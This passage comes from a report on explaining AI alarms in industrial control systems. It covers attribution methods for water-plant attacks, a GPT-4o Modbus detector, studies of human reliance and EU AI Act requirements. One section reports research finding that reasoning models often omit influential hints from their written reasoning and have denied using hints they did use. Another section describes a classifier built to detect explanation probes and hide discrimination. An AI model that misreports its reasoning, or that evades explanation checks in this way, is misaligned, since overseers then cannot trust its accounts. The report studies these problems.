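In *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on LIME by adding a term to its simple formula for each pair of readings. They averaged the explanations over the 50 time steps after each alarm. On SWaT, the new method ranked a manipulated device first only 7% of the time, compared with 6% for SHAP and LEMNA. The pair terms helped when attackers had manipulated several devices at once, raising the figure to 25%, compared with 10% for SHAP and LEMNA, though that comparison covers only eight detected attacks.

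On WADI, by contrast, SHAP ranked the right device first in 71% of attacks on a single device, and the new method did so in 53% to 56%. The same method can thus look nearly useless at one water plant and quite good at another, so a supplier's figures from elsewhere are a poor guide to how well its explanations will work at a new site.

The choice of baseline is important. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) takes replacement values from recorded normal moments when the other readings were similar, to avoid unrealistic combinations of readings. On SWaT, the method's top three readings contained 54% of the manipulated devices on average, compared with 39% for the best earlier method and 6% for standard SHAP.

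They also published results for each of 36 attacks, using two ways of searching for similar moments. One compresses the data with a neural network called a variational autoencoder, and the other uses a mapping technique called UMAP.

| Manipulated devices in the top three | Autoencoder search | UMAP search |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 17 attacks | 13 attacks |
| Some of them | 5 attacks | 9 attacks |
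| None of them | 14 attacks | 14 attacks |

Both versions failed on ten attacks. The autoencoder version fully located another four, including one on a valve and one on a pump, on which the UMAP version failed completely. Of the 17 attacks that the autoencoder version fully located, 13 involved sensors and four involved pumps or valves.

The successes also varied in strength. In one attack on a water-quality sensor, the forged sensor received 93% of the total attribution. In an attack on a pump, the correct pump ranked in the top three with only 12%. A list that shows ranks without weights would hide this difference from the operator. Mishra and colleagues don't report the ranking at the first alarm, which Fung and colleagues found difficult. Their method also takes about 22 seconds per window. Their study is probably the best evidence so far that explanations can find the fault in this kind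 of plant, but the method identified none of the manipulated devices in 39% of attacks.

*From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) reports near-perfect identification of root causes on SWaT. The method builds a statistical model of the whole plant and finds the readings that contribute most to making the plant's current state improbable. It doesn't explain the decisions of any separate detector, so even if it found every fault, an engineer couldn't use it to learn why a particular classifier raised an alarm.

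The near-perfect result calls for some caution. Evangelatos and colleagues compared their method only with GNNExplainer, which explains neural networks that work on graphs. GNNExplainer hardly ever put the true cause first, but they acknowledge that it may have accurately described a network that had learned irrelevant correlations. Also, as they included more of the plant's variables, the share of top-ranked readings that were correct rose to 100%, but a broader measure of ranking quality fell.

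### A language model that quotes its evidence

*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, as the detector itself. The messages it checked were in Modbus, a protocol that many industrial controllers use to exchange readings and commands. A program first reduced each message to six items, such as its function code, its length and the time since the previous message. GPT-4o then labelled the message "normal" or "critical", and was right about 98% of the time on two public datasets.

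A second request then asked the same model to explain the label by copying out the items that supported it. It was also asked to propose, where possible, one change to an item that would reverse the label. Kong and colleagues tested these records in four ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does every quoted item appear in the message? | Yes, in 100% of records |
| Does the label stay the same if only the quoted items remain? | Yes, in 96% of cases |
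| Does the label change if all the quoted items are removed? | Yes, in 73% of cases |
| Does the label change if the model's proposed change is made? | Yes, in 23% of cases |

The perfect score for quotation only rules out invented evidence. A model could quote an item exactly but have ignored it when choosing the label. The removal test is more informative. Removing the quoted items reversed 95% of "critical" labels but only 44% of "normal" ones. This difference makes sense if the model answers "normal" when nothing looks suspicious, because then no particular item is responsible for the label.

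The 23% is harder to interpret. The least favourable interpretation is that the model can't predict its own behaviour, since most of the changes it proposed to reverse the label didn't reverse it.

Redundant evidence could also produce a low figure. If an abnormal level and an abnormal flow are each enough to make a tank classifier raise the alarm, an explanation that names both is accurate, but returning only one of them to normal leaves the alarm on. The 95% for "critical" labels fits this reading, since the quoted items clearly mattered together. Some of the failures may also be changes that could not be applied, which Kong and colleagues counted as failures.

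If the evidence is redundant, the quoted items would not be at fault, but the proposed change would still be wrong, because the correct answer is that no single change reverses the label. Engineers could measure how often this happens by trying every possible one-item change on each message in a sample. If a different one-item change reverses the label, the model picked the wrong one, but if only a combination of changes does, the evidence was redundant.

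The system could also check each proposed change before showing it. A request took about a second, so the system could apply the change, ask for a new label and discard the proposal if the label stayed the same.

None of these tests shows whether an explanation identifies the cause. In one of the two datasets, Kong and colleagues labelled every message sent during an attack as critical. A record could therefore explain a label that counts as correct even though the message had nothing to do with the attack.

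### Do language models report their real reasons?

Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, an accurate account of the reasoning should mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

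Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models systematically underreport what influenced their answers, and describes earlier cases in which models denied seeing any hint after demonstrably using one. The exact rates deserve little weight, because *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) finds that the measured rate depends on which classifier judges whether a passage of reasoning acknowledges the hint.

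Von Arx and Deng of the evaluation organisation METR reached a more favourable conclusion in 2025, arguing that written reasoning can be very informative even if it is not completely faithful. When a hint was too complicated to use without working through it, models nearly always wrote the work down. This is less reassuring for a system like the Modbus detector, where a model can label six short items without any visible reasoning. The model also writes its label before its one-sentence justification, so the justification can't have influenced the label.

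*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a test that doesn't depend on hints. The tester rewrites the question to change the factors that the model called decisive, then checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implied. A plant could test the reasons that a model gives for an alarm in the same way.

### What attribution can't guarantee

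Attribution methods often give different explanations for the same alarm. In sample results that Fung and colleagues published with their software, the manipulated device in one SWaT attack ranked third by prediction error, ninth by LEMNA and fifteenth by both SHAP and saliency maps. Each ranking may correctly reflect what its method measures, but an operator who sees only one cannot tell that the technician would have been sent to a different device based on another.

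Some of the limits are mathematical. Two tank classifiers with the same Shapley values can respond differently to an abnormal level. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a much more general result. It covers methods whose attributions add up to the whole change in the score and that explain a sum of models by adding their explanations. SHAP and integrated gradients are two examples. For reasonably flexible models, such methods can be no better than random guessing at questions about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether a slightly higher reading would raise the score.

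Shapley values can also rank an irrelevant input first, as Huang and Marques-Silva showed in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). The following invented classifier does this. Its threshold is 0.5, and both readings are abnormal, but no alarm sounds:

| Level reading | Flow reading | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.05 | No |
| Abnormal | Normal | 0.45 | No |
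| Normal | Abnormal | 0.95 | Yes |
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 0.45 | No |

When the level is abnormal, the score is 0.45 regardless of the flow, so the flow reading is irrelevant to the missing alarm. Yet its Shapley value is 0.45, the average of 0.90 (if the flow changes first) and 0 (if it changes second). The level's Shapley value is −0.05, the average of 0.40 and −0.50. An engineer investigating why the alarm did not sound would see nearly all the attribution on the flow reading, even though it made no difference.

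Defenders of attribution have reasonable replies. The theorems show that a method can fail but don't establish how often it does. In the tests by Fung and colleagues, attribution usually ranked the manipulated device far higher than chance would. Marques-Silva and colleagues have proposed versions of the Shapley calculation that avoid the problem with irrelevant inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and testing the model directly to answer it, which a counterfactual does without any attribution.

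Developers can also deliberately build a model that produces misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built a classifier that discriminated by race on real cases. It detected the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate and applied a harmless rule to them, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination. A supplier could use the same method to hide a tank classifier's reliance on the time of day. Replacing readings with values from similar real moments, as Mishra and colleagues do, should make the test inputs harder to detect.

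An attacker can spoil a classifier's explanations without access to the classifier. Fung and colleagues compared sudden changes to a sensor's value with slow, steady changes that reached the same value. The convolutional network took about 20 minutes to detect the slow changes, compared with about three for the sudden ones, and LEMNA's average position worsened from 0.117 to 0.551, which is no better than a random order. The comparison included only five cases. Many sensors also drift slowly when they fail without an attacker.

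### An acceptance test

A plant can measure how well explanations work on its own equipment before it relies on them. The basic idea is to create faults with a known cause and see whether the explanation finds them:

1. Choose faults for every instrument, including on/off signals. Mishra and colleagues used six types that suit this purpose: a brief spike, a constant offset, added noise, slow drift, a reading stuck at its limit and a signal that drops to zero.
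2. Inject them into a simulator or an isolated part of the plant, so that the other readings react as they would in a real event. Editing old records is cheaper, but it leaves out these reactions.
3. Wait for the classifier to sound the alarm, and compute the explanation from only the data available at that moment. Repeat the calculation 25 and 50 seconds later.
4. Record the rank of the true cause among all the readings, and count the faults that set off no alarm.
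5. Compare the result with a ranking by prediction error or another simple method. If the simple ranking does as well, the plant doesn't need the complicated one.

Suppose the engineers inject 20 faults into each of the tank's five instruments, and 80 of the 100 faults set off an alarm:

| Faulty instrument | Alarms | True cause ranked first | True cause in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | 20 | 17 | 19 |
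| Inflow meter | 18 | 12 | 16 |
| Outflow meter | 18 | 11 | 16 |
| Valve signal | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Pump signal | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| All | 80 | 44 (55%) | 64 (80%) |

The results for the valve and the pump are seriously weak, even though the total of 80% in the top two looks respectable. The samples for single instruments are also small. Finding the valve in 6 of 12 alarms is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 79%, so the engineers should inject more faults there before drawing conclusions.

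A technician also needs to know how often the explanation is right when it ranks a particular instrument first. The level sensor ranked first in 17 of the 20 alarms that it caused. If it also ranked first in 25 of the other 60 alarms, then an explanation that ranks it first is right in only 17 of 42 cases, or 40%. The engineers would have to adjust this figure to the plant's real mix of faults, since instruments don't all fail equally often.

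The engineers should also run the explanation method on false alarms, where there is no faulty instrument to find. They can then check whether these explanations look any less definite than the ones for real faults.

For each alarm, the engineers can restore the top-ranked reading and rerun the classifier, which also tests faithfulness. If the score falls sharply but the reading was genuine, the explanation describes the classifier correctly, and the engineers should look at the detector or the timing. If the score hardly moves, they should restore several readings together to check for redundancy before concluding that the explanation method is at fault.

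## Whether explanations help people catch wrong decisions

An operator may read a correct explanation of the tank alarm and still accept a false alarm, so only an experiment with people can show whether explanations improve decisions. Researchers show participants a mix of right and wrong AI outputs, giving explanations to one group but not the other, and count how often each group accepts right outputs and wrong ones.

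To judge whether an explanation helps, researchers need to count both the right outputs and the wrong outputs that people accept. An explanation that makes people accept more of both has made them more trusting without making them better at telling right from wrong outputs. Researchers call it overreliance when someone accepts a wrong output they could have caught, and underreliance when someone rejects a right one. They call avoiding both "appropriate reliance".

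### Why opinions are weak evidence

Many studies instead ask users whether they trust a system or find its explanations helpful. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues built a dashboard for the Boxberg power plant in Germany and interviewed five of the plant's operators for about 15 minutes each in 2023. The dashboard showed similar past anomalies, related alarms, each signal's actual and expected values over time, and a chart of how much each sensor had contributed to the anomaly. All five operators gave the chart the highest rating, because they could use it to decide where to send a colleague to look.

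The chart ranks signals by the detector's error on each one, and Fung and colleagues found that a very similar ranking usually put the wrong device first. The Boxberg chart may do better because the plant and the detector are different, but the operators could not judge that in an interview. Nobody tested whether the dashboard helped the operators tell real anomalies from false ones.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites several studies in which explanations made people more confident or raised their opinion of the AI, and warns that neither necessarily leads to better decisions. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, found user studies in only 14% of cases, although most of the work aimed to help users make decisions.

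Even a count of accepted errors can mislead. An operator who has no gauge to check and shuts down at every tank alarm accepts every false alarm, but shutting down each time is still the right policy given the costs assumed earlier. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reliance by what the person could expect beforehand rather than by how each case turned out.

### Earlier findings from medicine and from meta-analyses

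Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately included bad AI advice in an influential trial, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. They gave hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

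According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the results, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a normal model and explanations than without AI. With a systematically biased model, accuracy was 11.3 points lower than without AI, and the explanations did not offset the harm. The clinicians worked from written cases and could not examine the patient or order another test, so some might have caught more errors at a bedside.

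Explanations can also add very little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The additional gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

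These results fit a wider pattern in experiments on people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 100 such experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (Hedges' g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the spread within the groups. Combinations did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

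Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people without it (g = 0.53). In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

In the 2026 analysis, explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone. This is the most favourable broad result for explanations, but it doesn't show that they help people catch errors. The gains were largest when the AI was better than the people, and then anything that persuades people to accept more of its answers will improve their results. Vaccaro and colleagues also call this part of their analysis exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from those without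 them in other ways.

### More acceptance without better judgement

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the two rates separately:

| | Advice alone | Advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People accepted right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| People overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The rise in the top row is statistically significant and the fall in the bottom row is not. Appropriate reliance, which combines the two, rose. But the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. With or without explanations, people were about 1.2 times as likely to accept right advice as wrong advice, assuming that everyone who didn't override wrong advice accepted it.

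Suppose the operators at the water plant treated their 1,095 alarms the same way. Without explanations, they would shut down needlessly 600 times and miss about 29 events, for a total loss of about 1,172 in the units used earlier. With explanations, they would shut down needlessly 623 times and miss about 24 events, for a loss of about 1,106. Explanations would reduce the loss by 6%, but only because they led operators to accept more alarms. Telling operators to shut down at every alarm would reduce it further, to 1,000.

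A language model's written explanation can also make people rely more on incorrect answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examines explanations, sources and inconsistencies in a model's answers. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large controlled experiment on those features, in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers cited sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves.

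### Tests with alerts, aircraft and power grids

In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) counted how many of a classifier's errors people caught in a task similar to the tank alarm case. Their tool picks out the measurements most relevant to a security alert. Thirteen people classified alerts in sets of four, with and without the tool. Each set included one false positive, where the classifier mistook harmless traffic for an attack, and one false negative, where it missed a real attack.

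| | All measurements | Tool's selection only | Tool's selection, with the option to see the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts classified correctly | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| False positives classified correctly | 0% | 53.8% | 0% |
| False negatives classified correctly | 84.6% | 92.3% | 61.5% |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |

With the selection, people were also more accurate than the tool alone, which scored 75%. This is encouraging, but 53.8% is only seven of 13 people, and 12 of the 13 had never used an intrusion detection system. The option to see everything always came last, so tiredness may have lowered the scores for that option.

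The experiment also doesn't compare having an explanation with having none, because participants saw attributions for and against each type of attack in every condition. The selection may have improved the attributions themselves, because the program computed them with a classifier trained on only the selected measurements. Singh and colleagues plan to test the tool with professional analysts.

Researchers have tested explanations with professionals in control rooms, but have mostly measured things other than whether people catch wrong decisions. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested 11 experienced controllers and 10 students. An algorithm suggested how to keep aircraft apart, and participants saw either the suggested routes alone or a heat map of safe and unsafe changes of course. Brain recordings indicated a lower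 workload with the heat map, and participants said in questionnaires that they were more willing to use it. In interviews, however, the experts preferred the plain display and worried that the heat map could hide critical information. The study didn't measure whether either display helped controllers reject a bad suggestion.

Controllers in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) did find mistakes when they watched two AI agents control simulated traffic. A display showed which aircraft each agent treated as relevant. In one case, the controllers saw that an agent treated one aircraft catching up with another as a risk, although it was only 12 knots faster, and they concluded that the agent was too cautious. These were informal sessions in which controllers thought aloud, so they don't show how many mistakes the controllers would have found without the display.

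The grid operator TenneT uses a tool that recommends ways to relieve overloaded power lines. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested it with all eight senior operators who use it. All eight completed the tasks, some with help, and the three who rated workload and usability gave nearly perfect scores. But none of the tasks included poor advice from the AI.

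That study received funding from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The project's wider evaluation plan has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS, the European Union's service for research results. The plan includes simulated cyberattacks and failures, and it measures people's workload, trust and user experience. The simulated failures would also be a good opportunity to count how many wrong recommendations operators accept.

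| Study | Participants | Compared with | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 13 people, nearly all novices | All measurements | Correct decisions, including caught errors |
| Dix and colleagues | 5 power-plant operators | Nothing | Opinions |
| Cartocci and colleagues | 11 air traffic controllers and 10 students | Plain display | Workload and opinions |
| *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* | Air traffic controllers | Nothing | Comments, including examples of mistakes found |
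| Viebahn and colleagues | 8 grid operators | Nothing | Task completion, workload, usability and trust |

None of the four studies with professionals counted how many errors participants caught with and without an explanation, probably partly because such a trial needs so many decisions. If operators reject 40% of wrong outputs without an explanation, researchers would need about 390 judgements of wrong outputs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% at the usual significance level. With eight operators, each would have to judge about 49 wrong outputs per condition, plus enough correct ones to make the test realistic.

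### When an explanation makes an answer easy to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that verifying must take less effort than solving the problem from scratch. This is their account of why some explanations work and most don't.

In their main example, an AI answers "yes" when asked whether a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws its path, the person can follow the line in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. This helps even if the AI is often wrong, because the person has to solve only the mazes where the path fails. A maze may still have a way out, though, even if the AI's path crosses a wall.

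Attributions rarely let people check whether a decision is correct. If an AI highlights the words that made it call a film review positive, those words may be positive even though the review as a whole is not. An AI can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, and someone who notices the bad reason may reject the answer. Explanations therefore have to do more than describe the model accurately. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness to the model less important than verifiability.

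They compared their account with earlier results on 29 decision tasks, asking whether people with AI explanations did better than both the people and the AI alone:

| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Team beat both | Team beat both, but also did so without explanations | Team did not beat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The split may look cleaner than it is, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, and it is easy to see an explanation as checkable after learning that it worked. The tasks with checkable explanations, such as mazes and trivia questions, also have definite answers, which many real decisions lack.

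Experiments that vary the effort of checking are stronger evidence. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five maze studies with 731 people and a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted wrong answers, as we should expect if people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many explanations in earlier studies failed because they didn't make checking easy enough.

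The medical results also fit this account. A heat map shows which areas of a scan the model relied on, but a doctor still has to make the diagnosis to know whether the model was right. By contrast, a reader can check a cited source by opening it and looking for the claim. The result from Singh and colleagues fits less well, because a shorter list of measurements is quicker to read but doesn't prove what kind of attack took place.

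For the tank alarm, Shapley values of 0.60 for the level and 0.30 for the flow give the operator nothing to verify. A more useful explanation is that the level should have fallen by 3 centimetres but the sensor reported a rise of 1 centimetre. The operator can confirm this mismatch from the flow readings, but as with the maze path, the check is only partial because it doesn't show which reading is false. A message telling the operator what level to look for on the sight glass would let them find out, even if it didn't explain how the classifier works.

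### Time pressure, workload and experience

Checking takes time, so an explanation that works in an unhurried experiment may fail in a control room. Participants in the study by Singh and colleagues took more than two minutes per alert even with the shorter list. Controllers told Cartocci and colleagues that they reached solutions faster with the plain display, and that the heat map suited training and planning better than live traffic.

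The evidence on workload is mixed. The heat map lowered measured workload, but the controllers complained of clutter and too much information. Viebahn and colleagues found that participants perceived almost no workload with the grid tool, but acknowledged that busier or more stressful conditions could change their results. A supplier who tests an explanation only on a quiet shift will not learn whether operators can use it when several alarms sound at once.

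Experience affects whether a person can check an explanation. The air traffic controllers knew that a 12-knot difference was too small to matter, but the agent might have convinced a novice looking at the same display that it did matter. At Boxberg, experienced control-room operators could read the coded sensor names on the dashboard, but younger field operators could not be expected to. Dix and colleagues therefore added plain-language names.

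Experience also matters after someone rejects an answer. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10% of the time at sorting images into 1,000 classes, and two people who can always tell when it is right. Alone, one person is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. With the AI they reach 82% and 55%, because each still has to find the right answer whenever the AI is wrong. Similarly, a plant operator who rejects a wrong diagnosis of a real fault still has to find the fault, although an operator who recognises a false alarm can usually keep the plant running.

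Less experienced people may be easier to mislead. Controllers interviewed by Cartocci and colleagues, especially students, sometimes doubted their own solutions when the AI proposed something different. Vaccaro and colleagues found that paid online participants gained less from AI than other people did. Experiments that recruit online participants could therefore understate the benefit to professionals.

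### Designing what the operator sees

The evidence is strongest for showing people something they can check. The maze studies support this, as does the finding that people relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources. The tank display could show the expected and reported changes in level side by side, along with where to find an independent gauge. The gauge is essential if someone may have tampered with the readings.

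Showing people more material does not always help them catch wrong decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who received separate advice for each type of input overrode wrong advice less often than people who received one combined recommendation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which people were especially misled when a picture and a text were both wrong, but questioned the AI when the two conflicted. Operators may therefore mistake a chart and a paragraph computed from the same false reading for two separate pieces of evidence. The display should show operators any conflict between the two.

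Another option is to ask for the operator's own judgement before showing the AI's, since people who see an explanation first can become anchored to it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of methods that make people think before they accept advice. But *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. People catch more wrong outputs but also reject more right ones. Singh and colleagues warn that this may be a particular problem with experienced analysts who already distrust AI.

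At the tank, that trade could be harmful. Suppose operators accept 90% of correct alarms and 60% of false ones, and asking for their judgement first lowers these rates to 75% and 45%. They avoid 150 needless shutdowns but miss about 14 more events, and the total cost rises from 790 to 925. If a missed event were only 5 times as costly as a needless shutdown, the same change would save money. A plant should know its costs before it adopts the method, and should not use it when a delay of seconds matters.

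A gentler version offers several options, with evidence for and against each, and lets the person choose. TenneT's tool does this for grid operators, and Singh and colleagues did the same for types of attack. Neither study compared this approach with giving a single recommendation, so we don't know how much it reduces overreliance.

Plants could also save operators' time by showing explanations only for uncertain cases, though the evidence for this is indirect. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), a preliminary study based on existing research, concludes that controllers are less likely to want an explanation when the AI's advice matches their own plan. The controllers interviewed by Cartocci and colleagues thought that AI support on demand would be most useful in complex situations. Singh and colleagues also simulated analysts who considered the tool's suggestions only when their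 own confidence was low. They did better than they had alone, but even taking suggestions at random helped modestly, so the benefit may have come mostly from the extra information.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations when the user's trust is low. It hypothesizes that these explanations will stop people from rejecting good advice without making them accept an equal amount of bad advice. This might help an operator who has started to ignore alarms because most of them are false, but it does not help one who already trusts the system too much.

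What triggers an explanation matters because a classifier can be wrong even when its score is high. If the display explains only alarms with borderline scores, an operator will get no explanation when an unfamiliar fault produces a score of 0.99. It would be safer to offer an explanation whenever the operator disagrees with the alarm or a physical check contradicts it, and on request for every other alarm.

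## What laws and regulators require for a single decision

A water plant might conclude from this evidence that buying a second gauge is better than explaining every alarm. The EU's AI Act, the broadest law on the subject, would probably permit that choice, because it does not require anyone to explain each tank alarm to the operator. The Act does give people a right to an explanation of some decisions about them, and it requires certain systems to keep records and let a person override their outputs. Aviation and medical regulators have their own rules or proposals, while operational technology has only voluntary guidance.

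### Explanations for people affected by a decision

The right to an explanation is in Article 86 of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes in a consolidated version of July 2026. A person has this right when three things are true:

- An organisation based a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system from the list in Annex III of the Act.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
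- The person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation. These must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, which is not the same as explaining the model. A benefits office might reply that software flagged the application, an official reviewed it, and the office refused it because of undeclared income. The article does not mention attributions or any other technical method, and it sets no deadline for the reply.

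Article 86 excludes point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure such as water, gas, heating, electricity and road traffic. If the plant shuts down over a false alarm and a hospital loses its water, the hospital can't use Article 86 to find out why. Any right to the plant's reasons would have to come from a contract or another law.

Whether Article 86 covers a patient who is refused treatment depends on how the software involved comes under the Act. Annex III includes software that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for healthcare services. Diagnostic software usually comes under the Act as part of a regulated medical product instead, and Article 86 does not apply to software covered that way.

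Under an older right in Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, people are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the decision must rest solely on automated processing, use personal data and have a legal or similarly significant effect. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU widened the first condition in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. An automated score now counts as a decision if it plays a determining role in what a company finally decides.

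Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc expects its practical effect to be limited. The article is most useful where software advises an official who makes the real decision, and where the software uses no personal data. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task, and suppliers may try to avoid Article 86 by arguing that their product is exempt.

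In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what counts as an adequate explanation of an automated decision (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated the customer as a poor risk. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If a company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court handling the case, which decides how much the customer may see.

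The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, helps someone contest a decision by showing which facts to check for mistakes. But Ignatiev and colleagues found that a single prediction often has many equally close counterfactuals. A company that has to give only one could choose the hardest to dispute.

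The words "actually applied" also make things harder for companies that use opaque models. An attribution that sounds reasonable but misdescribes the model does not seem to meet the court's standard, so companies that rely on attributions should test whether they accurately describe the model before sending them to customers.

None of this helps at the tank, because water levels are not personal data.

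### Is the tank classifier a high-risk system?

The AI Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems. In May 2026 the European Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, with examples of systems that do and do not qualify as high-risk. The Commission accepted comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the guidelines afterwards. The conditions below come from the draft, so a plant should check them against any final text.

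McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, lists three conditions for infrastructure. All of them must hold:

- The supplier intends the system to be a "safety component", meaning that it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.
- It helps to run critical digital infrastructure, manage road traffic, or supply water, gas, heating or electricity.
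- The authorities have designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

Because of the third condition, the same classifier could be high-risk at a large city's water plant and not at a small town's.

The first condition is harder to apply to the tank. One of the safety functions in the draft is detecting situations that may lead directly to physical harm, and a false level reading can lead to an overflow. The tank classifier also resembles two of the draft's high-risk examples. One is an AI system used as a pressure sensor in water pressure monitoring, and the other looks for anomalies in a power grid's data to monitor functions such as grid stability.

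The tank classifier also resembles some of the examples that are not high-risk. It looks for tampering as well as broken sensors, which makes it similar to an AI system that monitors the cybersecurity of energy networks. That system is not high-risk because the Commission distinguishes a safety component from a cybersecurity component. The classifier only raises an alarm, like the patrolling robots in heating plants that can detect problems but can't intervene. A plant may also have float switches that work without the classifier, just as the existing safety systems on gas pipelines keep working independently of the maintenance tool in another example.

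A supplier could therefore market nearly the same program either as overflow protection, which would probably be high-risk, or purely as intrusion detection, which probably would not be. This distinction makes little sense for operators, who usually can't tell whether a fault or an attacker caused a false level reading and need the same information either way.

### What the AI Act requires for a high-risk alarm

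If the classifier is high-risk, the duties start on 2 December 2027, after the EU postponed them from August 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make their existing systems comply by 2 August 2030. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* reports that the duties start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

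Although Article 86 leaves out critical infrastructure, three other articles still apply there.

**Article 12 (logs).** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Other articles require suppliers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months at the tank would produce about 287 alarms, of which about 25 would be right. That is enough to investigate a recent incident, but far too few to measure how often the classifier misses a false reading, for which the plant's engineers needed 300 examples. A plant that wants to measure its own error rates therefore has to keep its logs for years.

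Article 13 requires the supplier to make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and limitations and, "where applicable", any capabilities that help explain its output. This seems to allow a classifier that offers no local explanations, as long as users can tell what its output means.

Knowing the probability that an alarm is right would best help the tank's operators interpret it. The supplier can't state this figure in general instructions, because it varies from plant to plant. A supplier could therefore meet the requirement on accuracy and still leave operators believing that an alarm is 95% likely to be right. The plant would have to calculate the true figure, 8.7%, itself.

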